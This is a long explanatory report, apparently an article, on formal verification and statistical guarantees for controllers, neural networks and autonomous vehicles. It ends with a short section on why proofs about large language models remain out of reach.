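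In the example, for x between 1 and 10, the expected fall changes by at most 15 per unit of x. If grid points are 0.04 apart, every state is within 0.02 of a grid point, so its expected fall is at most 0.3 smaller than at that point. The expected fall is at least 5/12 at every grid point, so 225 points are enough to prove that it is positive throughout this range. With the same number of points along each of eight variables, the grid would have more than 10¹⁸ points. This approach works better with networks and noise, but high dimensions are a problem for it too.

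The two lines of research are close in other ways. Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy used neural supermartingales in 2021 to prove that randomised programs terminate. Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee published certificates for reach-avoid requirements in 2023. A reach-avoid certificate combines both kinds of reasoning from the example. V falls on average until the system reaches the target, and V is so high in the unsafe region that the system is unlikely to enter it.

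Rickard, Abate and Margellos use the training samples themselves, instead of a solver, to calculate a statistical guarantee for the certificate, according to Abate. This needs no equations of motion and avoids the solver's limits on size, but the result holds only with a stated confidence and is not a proof.

### Certificates for any LTL formula

In 2024 Abate, Giacobbe and Roy introduced supermartingale certificates for all omega-regular properties, which are the requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. These include every property that an LTL formula can describe. They also include requirements that go beyond reaching a target or avoiding an unsafe set, such as visiting regions A and B again and again.

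As in LCRL, an automaton runs alongside the system. It is a Streett automaton, which has one or more pairs of sets (A, B). It accepts a run if, for every pair, a run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. The certificate for a pair is a non-negative function W with these properties:

- In A but outside B, W falls by at least a fixed ε on average.
- Outside both sets, W does not rise on average.
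- In B, W may take any non-negative value at the next step.

Every visit to A uses up some of W, and only a visit to B can restore it. So, with probability 1, a run that keeps returning to A also keeps returning to B.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from the 2024 work. The system is again x′ = 0.5x + w, but w stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and x starts at 100. The requirement is that x must not drop below −1 before it settles between −1 and 1 for good. Set A contains the automaton states in which x has not settled, and B is empty. W must therefore fall at every step until x settles. That takes at most seven steps, because 100/2⁷ is 0.78 and the noise can add at most 0.2 in total.

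The 2024 certificates prove that a property holds with probability 1. In 2025 the same three researchers extended them to prove lower bounds on the probability. At the same conference, Henzinger, Žikelić and two colleagues presented their own certificates for such bounds. As of 2026, Abate and colleagues know of no method that learns omega-regular certificates from data, although such methods exist for termination, stability and reach-avoid requirements.

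### What "complete" means for a proof rule

A system can satisfy a requirement and still have no certificate of a given kind. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) illustrate this with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. While in debt, the gambler wins each toss with a lower probability, say 0.4. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there forever.

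The earlier certificates could not prove this. They require a function whose value falls by a fixed amount on average at every step while the gambler is solvent. By Foster's theorem, such a function exists only if the expected time until the gambler is in debt is finite. With a fair coin, the gambler is certain to fall into debt, but the expected time is infinite, so no such function exists.

The new rule splits the proof into parts. From a debt of $1, the probability of ever becoming solvent again is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and it is lower for larger debts, so the gambler cannot keep escaping from debt forever. A second function, equal to s + 1 for wealth s of at least 0, proves that a solvent gambler always ends up in debt. This function does not fall on average, but it falls by 1 with probability one half at each toss, which is enough under the new rule. When a requirement holds only with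 some probability, another function bounds the chance of leaving the region where the argument works.

In a paper from May, Abate and Ichtchenko prove that this approach is complete for Markov chains with countably many states, such as the gambler's wealth in whole dollars. If such a chain satisfies an omega-regular property with probability 1, there are functions that meet the rule. If it satisfies the property with probability p, there are functions that prove a lower bound of at least p − ε, for any ε > 0.

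"Complete" here means only that a certificate exists, whereas a complete verifier always reaches a verdict given enough time. The existence of a certificate does not guarantee that training a network will produce one. The proof constructs some of the functions from the exact probabilities of returning to a region, which are usually unknown. A small network may be unable to represent such a function, training may not find it, and the solver may be unable to check it. The theorem also does not cover the continuous states of most robots, and Abate and Ichtchenko leave both that extension and automation to future work.

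### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning may be able to find these functions. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted reward from each state, and standard algorithms already estimate it. Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, a simple transformation turns the value function of a successful policy into a Streett certificate. Abate and Agustín Martínez-Suñé were at Oxford, and Daniel Contro, Giacobbe and Roy were at Birmingham.

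In their first design, the system earns a reward of 1 at every step in B, or in a region from which it will never visit A or B again. With discount factor γ, the total discounted reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is W = 1/(1 − γ) − V. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot is k steps from a dock where it will stay forever. Its value V is 10 × 0.9ᵏ, so W falls at each step, as a certificate must, from 2.71 three steps away to 1.9, then 1, then 0 at the dock.

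The falls shrink with distance from the rewarded region, and from 100 steps away the first is only about 0.00003. No fixed ε would work without a limit on the expected time to reach that region, so the theorem assumes one. This design also requires knowing where the policy will end up.

The second design needs only the specification. It rewards visits to B, penalises visits to A outside B, and discounts only at those visits. However, the minimum ratio of reward to penalty grows exponentially with H, an upper limit on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B. At γ = 0.99, the minimum is 8.4 if H is 7 and about 15,000 if H is 500. Learning algorithms tend to perform poorly with rewards on such different scales.

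The researchers tested both designs on a 20 by 20 grid where moves go in the intended direction two thirds of the time. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. All the certificates for the successful policies passed the check, and those for the others failed. PRISM confirmed the probabilities, which ranged from 2% to 83% for the unsuccessful policies. The experiment supports the theorems but does not test the method's main promise, because the team calculated the values exactly from a known model instead of training a network. A network's approximate values could break the conditions at some states.

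### When the model is wrong

All the proofs in this section depend on the equations or probabilities in the model. One remedy is to prove the result for a family of models. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026), neither of whom is at Oxford, treat each unknown parameter, such as a failure rate, as an extra state variable that stays fixed throughout a run. A single certificate then covers every value in a given range. Fixing the parameter also avoids the unrealistic redrawing of weights in the Bayesian reach-avoid study. They tested their algorithms, which require polynomial models, on random walks.

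Another remedy is to check the certificate while the system operates. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches a single run and raises an alarm when the certificate's value no longer seems to fall as required. Of the five researchers, only Konstantin Kueffner is at Oxford.

The certificate can rise by chance even when it is valid, so the monitor keeps a running score, called its wealth, which starts at 1. At each step it bets part of this wealth that the certificate will fall by less than it should. If the certificate is valid, the wealth cannot grow on average, so it is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, an alarm threshold of 20 then limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, however long the system runs.

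Their example is a robot that moves 0.01 towards a target at each step or slips back by the same distance. The certificate is the distance to the target, and the model gives a slip probability of one quarter. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The average multiplier is 1 when the robot slips a quarter of the time. On a slope where it slips half the time, the robot makes no progress on average, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 35 steps.

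The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. The monitor gets no evidence about the slope until the robot reaches it, and if the danger is a cliff instead of a delay, 35 steps may be too many.

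## Finite models of noisy and partly unknown systems

A certificate proves a property of a continuous system without dividing up its states, but it requires finding a suitable function first. Abate, Parker and their co-authors also use finite abstractions, which avoid this search. They divide the state space into cells, treat each cell as one state, and solve the resulting finite model with PRISM. The hard part is making sure that the answer also holds for the continuous system.

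### Cells and targets

Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, study systems whose next state x′ depends linearly on the present state x and the control input u:

x′ = Ax + Bu + q + w

They know A, B and the constant q, but not the distribution of the noise w. All they have is a set of noise samples from experiments or a simulator. The controller must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps and avoid obstacles on the way. The method has five steps:

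1. Divide a bounded part of the state space into cells, so that the goal and the obstacles consist of whole cells. One extra state represents everything outside, and entering it counts as failure.
2. Create one action per cell, which aims for the cell's centre, d. The action is available in another cell only if, from every point there, some permitted input would lead exactly to d without noise.
3. For each action, use the samples to compute a range for the probability that noise carries the system from d into each cell.
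4. Let PRISM find the policy with the best worst-case probability of success in the resulting interval MDP.
5. If this probability is too low, double the number of samples and return to step 3.

During operation, the controller looks up the current cell, takes the policy's action and calculates the input from the exact state. The next state is d + w wherever the system was in the cell, so all points in a cell have the same transition probabilities. Grouping them therefore adds no error that could build up from step to step. This is an advantage over the reach-avoid method for Bayesian networks, whose losses multiply with every step.

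But this method requires the system to have as many independent inputs as state variables. A drone has three inputs but six variables, for position and velocity in three directions, so Badings and colleagues treat two time steps as one, which gives six inputs. The cells must also be small. In a large cell, the system may be unable to reach the target point d in one step from some points, which makes the action unavailable in the whole cell.

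### From samples to an interval

Suppose an action aims for 0, the noise is equally likely to take any value from −4 to 4, and the cell of interest runs from −1 to 1. The true probability of landing in the cell is 0.25, but the engineer doesn't know this. Out of N = 100 samples, 25 land in the cell. If the interval may be wrong with probability at most β = 0.01, its two ends are the solutions of:

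Pr(at least 25 hits in 100, if each has probability p_low) = β/(2N) = 0.00005

Pr(at most 25 hits in 100, if each has probability p_high) = β/(2N) = 0.00005

This gives an interval from 0.108 to 0.443. With 12,800 samples and the same share of hits, the interval would be about 0.23 to 0.27. The calculation needs only a count, which makes it practical for models with millions of transitions.

The bound comes from the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with sampled constraints, and the division by N makes it wider than necessary. The cell is fixed before sampling, so the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. The standard exact interval for a binomial proportion is therefore also valid, and runs from 0.147 to 0.377 at the same confidence.

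Cells that no sample hits are a more serious problem. For zero hits in 100 samples, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.094 on the probability of reaching the cell, but Badings and colleagues set this bound to 0. If the cell is an obstacle and the true probability of reaching it is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that all 100 samples miss it and the model treats a collision as impossible. The other intervals may be pessimistic enough to make up for this, but the proof does not cover it.

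### A drone, a building and a spacecraft

In the first benchmark, a drone has 64 time steps to fly through simulated turbulence to a goal area. The model has 25,516 states. With 3,200 samples, it had 23.7 million transitions, and the guaranteed probability of success reached the target of 0.75. The controller took a short, narrow route between obstacles in mild turbulence and a longer, safer one in strong turbulence.

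Badings and colleagues also built an ordinary MDP that used the observed frequencies as if they were exact. In 10,000 simulated flights per controller, the controllers from this model succeeded much less often than PRISM had predicted. A likely reason is that the policy picks the actions with the highest estimated probability of success, and those estimates are often too high by chance. The controllers from the interval model always succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

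The second benchmark is to bring both rooms of a two-room building to 20 °C within eight hours. The system has only four state variables, the temperatures of the two rooms and two radiators, but its finite model has 35,722 states and up to 218 million transitions. More samples again raised the guaranteed probabilities. In a one-room version, the results were similar to those of StocHy, an earlier tool that requires a known noise distribution. StocHy took 45 minutes to build its model, compared with about seven seconds for the new method.

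A third benchmark, in which a spacecraft has to dock with another within eight steps, shows how far the guarantees lie below actual performance:

| Samples | Guaranteed | Simulated | Guaranteed, 10× noise variance | Simulated, 10× noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

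The simulated success rate hardly changed with the number of samples, so extra data mostly helped to prove that the controller was good rather than to improve it. One competing method, which also uses samples but gives no confidence bound, predicted a success rate of 0.40 under the stronger noise and achieved 0.19.

### Confidence in the whole model

The β of 0.01 in these benchmarks applies to a single transition. The final guarantee is certain to hold only if every interval is correct, and the chance that at least one is wrong is bounded by the sum of the individual chances. Even with one action for each of the drone's 25,515 cells, that sum is at least 255. A probability bound above 1 is useless, so the theory gives no overall confidence for the drone's 0.75.

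Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, correct this in an extended version of the work. Their example is a satellite that approaches another in orbit while avoiding a third. Its six state variables are divided into 11 × 23 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 158,125 cells. On a regular grid, a transition's probability depends only on where the cell lies relative to the target, which leaves about 6.4 million distinct intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, each may fail with a probability of at most:

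β = 0.05 / 6,358,270 ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻⁹

By Hoeffding's formula, going from 0.01 to this value takes less than four times as many samples for the same precision. With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.56, and the simulated probability was 0.74. The team deliberately made the noise strong.

The number of cells is harder to reduce. With only five cells for each of four variables, the satellite model had 339 million transitions. With 20,000 samples, it had 560 million and exceeded the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. The team stayed within the limit by merging states with similar success probabilities at each time step and assigning each group its lowest probability. But if all six variables had 23 cells, there would be 148 million cells before merging.

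The samples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the noise in operation. Wind may not meet these conditions, because a gust that pushes a drone off course in one step may still be blowing in the next, and samples from calm weather are a poor guide to a storm. If the real noise differs from the sampled noise with probability 1% at each of the drone's 32 double steps, a guarantee of 0.75 could fall to about 0.47. Badings and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a fixed distribution may be questionable, and they do not determine how much the guarantee weakens when the distribution changes.

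### Equations with unknown parameters

So far only the noise has been unknown. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) let the equations contain parameters known only to lie in a given range, such as a drone's mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Nothing indicates which masses are more likely, so they do not assign probabilities to these values and instead require the guarantee to hold for every mass in the range.

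The controller plans as if the mass were 1 kg. The true next state is the planned one plus the noise and an error due to the wrong mass. The method encloses all possible errors in a box, so each noise sample gives a box of possible next states instead of a point. The program counts only the boxes that lie entirely inside the cell to compute the lower end of the interval, and every box that touches the cell to compute the upper end. If 18 of 100 boxes lie inside the cell and 31 touch it, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.46, with 99% confidence in each end.

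In a test with almost no random noise, the drone had to travel a set distance without exceeding a speed limit. Its simulated success rate met the guarantee for every starting state and every mass in the range. A controller that ignored the uncertainty failed to meet its guarantee from 6% of starting states at the extreme masses.

The same idea can make a large system manageable. A building with five rooms has ten state variables. At 375 cells per room, the coarsest grid in the study, the whole building would have more than 7 × 10¹² cells. Badings and colleagues analyse one room at a time and treat heat from the neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance. This disturbance is limited because neighbouring rooms differ by at most 5 °C as long as all rooms stay in the permitted range. Analysing one room took between six seconds and eight minutes, depending on the grid, while analysing just two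 rooms together exceeded the available memory.

Splitting the building into rooms weakens the result. If each room is guaranteed to stay in range with probability 0.95, the guarantee for all five together may be only 0.75. The bound for each room also allows for its neighbours being as hot or cold as possible at every step, which would rarely happen in a real building.

### Environments not seen in training

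A delivery robot may have to work in many buildings, each with its own floors and crowds. A parametric MDP describes such a family of environments with probabilities that depend on parameters, such as how slippery the floor is. In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Rickard, Abate and Margellos assume that the parameters follow an unknown distribution. They sample environments, compute one policy that works in all of them, and bound the risk that it falls short in a new one.

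The simplest way to get such a bound is to test a finished policy in fresh environments, much as Marzari and colleagues test a box of inputs with random points. If the policy meets its target in all 300 of 300 independent environments, the engineer can be 95% confident that it will meet the target in at least 99% of environments from the same source. Scenario theory lets the engineer use the environments from which the policy was computed, with a correction for having fitted the policy to them.

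This guarantee contains two probabilities, so a robot that "succeeds with probability 0.9 in 99% of buildings" could still fail every time in the other 1%. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), also treat the probabilities within each sampled environment as unknown. They learn an interval MDP for each environment and give a single guarantee that covers both the error from sampling environments and the error from estimating the probabilities within them.

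Learning those intervals can take many trials. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) reduces the number for systems that consist of separate parts. Five machines with four conditions each have 1,024 joint conditions, but if the machines' uncertainties are independent, it is enough to learn intervals for the 20 individual conditions.

The worst case is then harder to compute. If two machines each fail with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, the chance that both fail is the product of two unknowns, and the set of possible joint distributions is no longer convex, as standard optimisation methods require. The paper's main theoretical contribution is to turn these problems into linear programs that computers can solve efficiently. In the experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues obtained better policies and tighter guarantees than existing methods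 did from the same kind of data. The gain depends on the parts being independent, which they might not be if they share a power supply.

### A small network in place of the equations

The sampling methods above need linear equations, or at least equations that someone has approximated by linear ones with a known error. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe introduced a way to find such approximations automatically in *Neural Abstractions*. They train a small ReLU network N to imitate the system's equations, ẋ = f(x), and then prove that its error never exceeds some ε in the region of interest. The abstraction is the system

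ẋ = N(x) + d, where d can be any disturbance of size at most ε

Every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the abstraction for some choice of d, so if no trajectory of the abstraction reaches an unsafe state, the original system is safe.

For example, suppose air resistance slows a vehicle according to v̇ = −v², with the speed v scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With r for ReLU, one neuron and a linear term are enough for a rough imitation:

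N(v) = −0.5v − r(v − 0.5) + 0.031

Its error is at most 0.032. The neuron is off below 0.5 and on above it, so the abstraction has two modes, each with a linear equation. A larger network gives one mode for each region on which it is linear. The result is a linear hybrid automaton, which existing tools can analyse. The network thus determines the partition, and small pieces can be limited to places where the equations bend sharply.

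The disturbance d makes the abstraction less precise. The real vehicle always slows down, but at v = 0.1 the abstraction also allows it to speed up slightly. The abstraction can still be used to prove that a vehicle starting at 0.5 never exceeds 0.5, but not that it always slows down. Using four equal pieces instead of two would reduce the error to about a quarter, but there would be more modes to analyse. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) studies this choice and adds two alternatives: simpler networks whose output is constant on each piece, and smooth non-linear networks that have no pieces.

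Proving the error bound ε is the hardest step, because it has to hold at every point, not only at the training samples. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) therefore includes both the average error and the largest error in each batch in the training loss, then certifies the bound with a neural network verifier. The bound is certified only against the written equations, so the engineer has to increase ε to cover anything the equations leave out, such as a worn tyre or a shifting load.

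## How far the guarantees reach for autonomous vehicles

An autonomous car turns camera images into steering commands in several stages. Neural networks pick out lights, signs and road users and estimate how the car itself is moving. A planner then chooses a manoeuvre, and a controller turns it into steering and braking. Some designs use a single network for everything. These are the main results from Oxford researchers and their co-authors at each stage:

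| Stage | Proved | Only tested | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading signs and lights | Label stays fixed under tiny or local changes to single images | Traffic lights and objects under attack | Real rain and glare |
| Estimating the car's own motion | – | Networks that infer motion from images | Effect of errors on planning |
| Predicting other road users | Exact regions for a pedestrian network with four numerical inputs | – | Prediction from camera images |
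| Choosing a manoeuvre | Failure bound for car following over seven steps; value of parking games | – | Dense traffic |
| Steering and braking | Stability and safety of models with few variables | Learned controllers in simulation | Full vehicle dynamics |
| Camera to steering in one network | – | Bayesian steering in a simulator | Real roads |

Most of the proofs assume that the previous stage's output is correct. The car-following bound, for example, assumes exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Combining the rows therefore does not give a proof about a whole car.

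### The Mobile Autonomy programme

Some of the early work on perception came out of Mobile Autonomy (EPSRC grant EP/M019918/1), a programme worth £5 million, according to The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics*. Paul Newman of Oxford's engineering department led it, with Kwiatkowska, Ingmar Posner and Niki Trigoni as co-investigators. The partners included Nissan, Network Rail, BP, the UK Space Agency and the engineering firm Ricardo. The programme covered all kinds of ground robots, from warehouse machines to cars, and its planned research ranged from basic science to early applied questions. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy* describes "flagships", each linking a line of research to a physical robot and a series of demonstrations.

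One theme of the programme was safety, trust and integrity. Its members planned a verification framework that could guarantee a robot meets its design objectives, and ultimately hoped to generate correct software directly from quantitative specifications. The University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* lists three selected publications for the theme, from 2017 and 2018. Two, DeepVO and VINet, are about visual odometry, in which a network estimates a camera's movement from a sequence of images. The third is about how soft objects deform. All three present new networks for perceiving or predicting the physical world rather than ways to verify networks.

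The grant also supported Kwiatkowska's part in the tests of image classifiers by Wicker and colleagues. They took networks that other people had built and found errors in all of them, which is nearly the opposite of building software that is correct by construction.

### Traffic lights

Nexar, a company that makes dashboard cameras, published more than 18,000 images for a competition, each labelled as showing a red light, a green light or no light. The winning network was small, with three convolutional layers and one other hidden layer, and was right more than 90% of the time. Its input was an image of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 values.

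Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV, their game-based search tool, on 1,000 of these images. On average, altering 4.85 values was enough to change the network's classification, and the search took 0.303 seconds per image. SafeCV can set a value to its minimum or maximum, so the altered pixel can be visible, but a person would still read the light correctly.

A second test used SafeCV to change the network's label to green on the 500 images that it had not already labelled green. This succeeded on every image, taking an average of 0.21 seconds and altering an average of 3.23 values, just over the three in a single pixel.

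The second test needed fewer changes than the first, which is odd because aiming for one particular label is harder than aiming for any wrong one. The likely reason is that the first test included green lights. If the search did equally well on the other 500 images in both tests, the green lights must have needed about 6.5 changes on average. A false green, the more dangerous error, would then have been easier to cause.

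In the next test, Wicker and colleagues photographed a few traffic lights in Oxford and altered the photographs until YOLO, a fast and widely used object detector, got them wrong. They then printed one of the altered images and photographed the print at several angles and distances. YOLO still mistook the lights for ovens, television screens or microwaves, and in one case for a pizza, although it recognised them in the unaltered versions. These results go against a 2017 argument by Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth that adversarial examples are no cause for concern in self-driving cars because they stop working when the camera's distance or angle changes.

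This refutes the claim that such examples never survive a change of viewpoint. It does not show how often they survive, and a photograph of a flat print is easier to control than a real light at a junction. Wicker and colleagues call the traffic-light example somewhat artificial because a real controller would also use other sensors.

Adding sensors helps less if they tend to fail at the same time. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But heavy rain can affect both at once, and they could then both miss it close to 1% of the time.

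### Bayesian steering in a simulator

A single network that maps images directly to steering has no separate stages to verify, but it may be able to indicate when its output is uncertain. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal tested this on modified versions of PilotNet, a steering network from NVIDIA. They ran each image through the network 128 times, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time, and compared the outputs.

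The most useful measure was mutual information, which is high when individual runs give confident but contradictory answers. If half the runs assign all the probability to going left and half assign it all to going right, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every run assigns equal probability to both, it is 0. In results the researchers call preliminary, mutual information changed markedly up to five seconds before a crash. The simulated car drove at about 15 miles per hour, so it would travel about 34 metres in that time.

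In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues moved to CARLA, a more realistic simulator, and added a formal definition of safety. The network took small greyscale images from one front camera and output a steering angle. Only its last few layers were Bayesian. All the training images were recorded in clear weather at noon.

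They define two probabilities. The first, probabilistic safety, is about the whole drive:

η₁ = Pr(the car is in the safe set at every step from 0 to T)

The second, decision confidence, is about a single image o, where π(o) is the chosen steering angle and f_w(o) is the angle from a network with weights w drawn from the posterior:

η₂ = Pr_w(|f_w(o) − π(o)| ≤ ε)

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and half the sampled networks would pass it on the left and half on the right. Averaging their steering angles would steer the car straight into the obstacle. Choosing left avoids the collision, but the confidence is only 0.5, which reveals the ambiguity.

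Michelmore and colleagues estimate both probabilities by sampling and use Hoeffding's formula to choose the number of samples. They report results to within 0.05 but do not state the confidence level.

In the first experiment, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. It slowed down and alerted the operator if confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and handed over control if confidence fell below 0.6. It also slowed down if confidence was high but the mutual information exceeded 0.45. In unfamiliar conditions, the car always crashed without this system and avoided a crash in 90% of runs with it. In the familiar setting, the car was safe in every run and never handed over control.

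Uncertainty did warn of these crashes, but the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how it behaved in earlier runs towards the same kind of obstacle. The result shows that one can tune an alarm for a known danger, which is easier than catching an unknown one.

The second experiment measured how often the car took the first exit of a roundabout without leaving its safe path, with three ways of approximating the posterior:

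| Method | Safe runs across all weathers |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | 91% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 58% |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. It scored 87% across all conditions except rain, and 58% when rain was included. This drop is consistent with the controller failing every rainy run, if a third of the runs were rainy. If only a tenth had been rainy, the same controller would have scored 78%. The guarantee therefore applies to the mix of weather chosen in CARLA, and would have to be recalculated for a city with a different climate.

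Michelmore and colleagues expect that retraining in all weathers would restore the perfect score, but they did not test this. For the roundabout, they report only the safety scores, not whether uncertainty rose before the car left its path. Dropout in the rain would have been the most informative case, because a useful uncertainty alarm has to work when the network is most often wrong.

### From one image to a whole drive

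Every new image needs its own certificate, so an hour's drive at 30 images per second would need 108,000. If the certifier returned "unknown" for only 1% of images and the car handed over control each time, there would be 18 interruptions a minute. Certificates also would not catch ordinary mistakes, and the Nexar winner could have been wrong on almost one image in ten without any attack.

Norm balls also don't fit the changes that weather causes. Suppose low sun raises every value in a Nexar image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance from the original is then 0.2 × √37,632, or about 38.8. A ball of that radius also contains every image in which 500 pixels switch between black and white. If the original shows a red light that fills fewer pixels than that, some images in the ball show a green light instead, so no good classifier could give the whole ball one label.

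Uniform brightening is simple to handle because it depends on a single unknown number, the amount added to every value. A verifier can bound the outputs over the range of that number alone. Rain is much harder because nobody has an exact formula for all the ways drops can distort an image, so a proof over simulated rain may not hold for real rain.

Errors also persist from one image to the next, so the error rate per image is not enough to determine how dangerous a network is. If a network misreads 1% of images independently, the probability of ten misreadings in a row is 10⁻²⁰, and averaging over a few images would remove nearly all of the danger. If the same 1% comes from minutes of glare, a car that has just misread one image will almost certainly misread the next nine.

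Steering errors can compound because each decision affects what the camera sees next. A small error can put the car at an angle that never occurred in training, where another error is more likely. Michelmore and colleagues give this as a reason to simulate whole drives, since measuring uncertainty image by image does not show how a car that acts on those measurements will behave.

### Proofs as evidence in a safety case

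Engineers justify complex systems with a safety case, a structured argument in which many pieces of evidence support a claim. A certificate can be one of those pieces, so it does not have to prove the whole car safe. For example, a safety case might claim that camera noise will not make a car run a red light. A certificate could show that noise up to a certain size never changes the label on a set of test images. Measurements would have to show that the camera's noise stays below that size, and road tests would have to show that the images are representative.

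A certificate can reasonably play this role, which requires much less than a proof about the whole car. But it then supports only as much as the weakest of the other pieces allows. A certificate would be more valuable for components whose inputs are few and well understood, such as the logic that decides when to brake, than for a camera network.

British rules allow such evidence but do not require it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). They describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, adapting to weather and operating only within the vehicle's design limits. The draft sets no numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one.

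The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires a documented safety case and a safety management system for pilots without a safety driver. Its vehicle requirements refer to standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles, and do not include a formal proof. An applicant may propose an unlisted method but has to explain why it is equivalent, and a verification team could use that route.

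The international rules follow the same approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to a GlobalAutoRegs report on an earlier session of the forum, the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, according to UN News (2026). A statistical guarantee obtained in the CARLA simulator would therefore need separate evidence that CARLA resembles real road conditions.

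The evidence that the British government cites for a deployed system is statistical, not a formal proof. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in the United States, Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Waymo's own peer-reviewed research. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Crash statistics would not show whether an operator also uses proofs in its own safety case. Britain has no comparable record yet, and Wayve and Uber's taxi service in London was still supervised in September 2026, according to Wilson's *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (2026).

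Like the million clean miles discussed earlier, this mileage is weak evidence about the rarest crashes. To rule out a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, more than five times the distance in Waymo's study. A proof does not depend on observing crashes, so it could help provide some of the missing evidence, but only for causes of crashes that the model includes.

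## How far the guarantees reach for large models

Engineers can describe a car's task using positions and speeds. A large language model can answer questions on any subject in any words, so it is less clear what a proof about it should establish. The proof could cover the model itself, showing for example that it never explains how to make a weapon. It could also cover something the model produces, such as a program, or the software that limits what the model can do. Proofs about programs and software already exist at a useful scale, but proofs about large models themselves do not.

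### The model itself

Size is the most obvious obstacle. In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool failed on many cases involving even small vision transformers, with at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many. Larger networks than those in the competition have been certified, but GPT-3 would still be about 2,300 times too large for a verifier that could handle transformers a thousand times the size of the competition's.

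A transformer's attention layers make this worse. They compare the words of a text by multiplying their vectors, then use the results to set how much each word influences the others. When the input may vary, both factors in each product vary. Suppose x and y can each be anything from −r to r. The product xy equals −r² at two opposite corners of this square, and the centre lies halfway between them, so any linear lower bound must be −r² or less at the centre, where the true value is 0. The error is therefore at least r², compared with r/2 for the upper line of a ReLU neuron with the same range. At r = 0.1 the product's error is smaller, 0.01 against 0.05, but at r = 4 it is 16 against 2. Ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the errors of attention grow quickly in a deep network. Splitting also helps less, because a product stays curved however small the pieces are, whereas a ReLU neuron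 becomes exactly linear on each piece after one split.

A verifier for a classifier also has only a few labels to consider, while a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. A certificate that the next token stays the same would be of little use, because an answer that begins with "Certainly" instead of "Yes" can be just as good, and an answer that begins with the same word can become harmful later.

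Nobody has a formula for which answers count as harmful. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face theoretical as well as practical limits. Young shows that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. This alone does not rule out verification in practice, since exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools solve thousands of such problems every year. The lack of a specification is a bigger problem, because a faster verifier would not provide one.

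The property may also be false. If some prompt gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, no method can prove that the model never does so.

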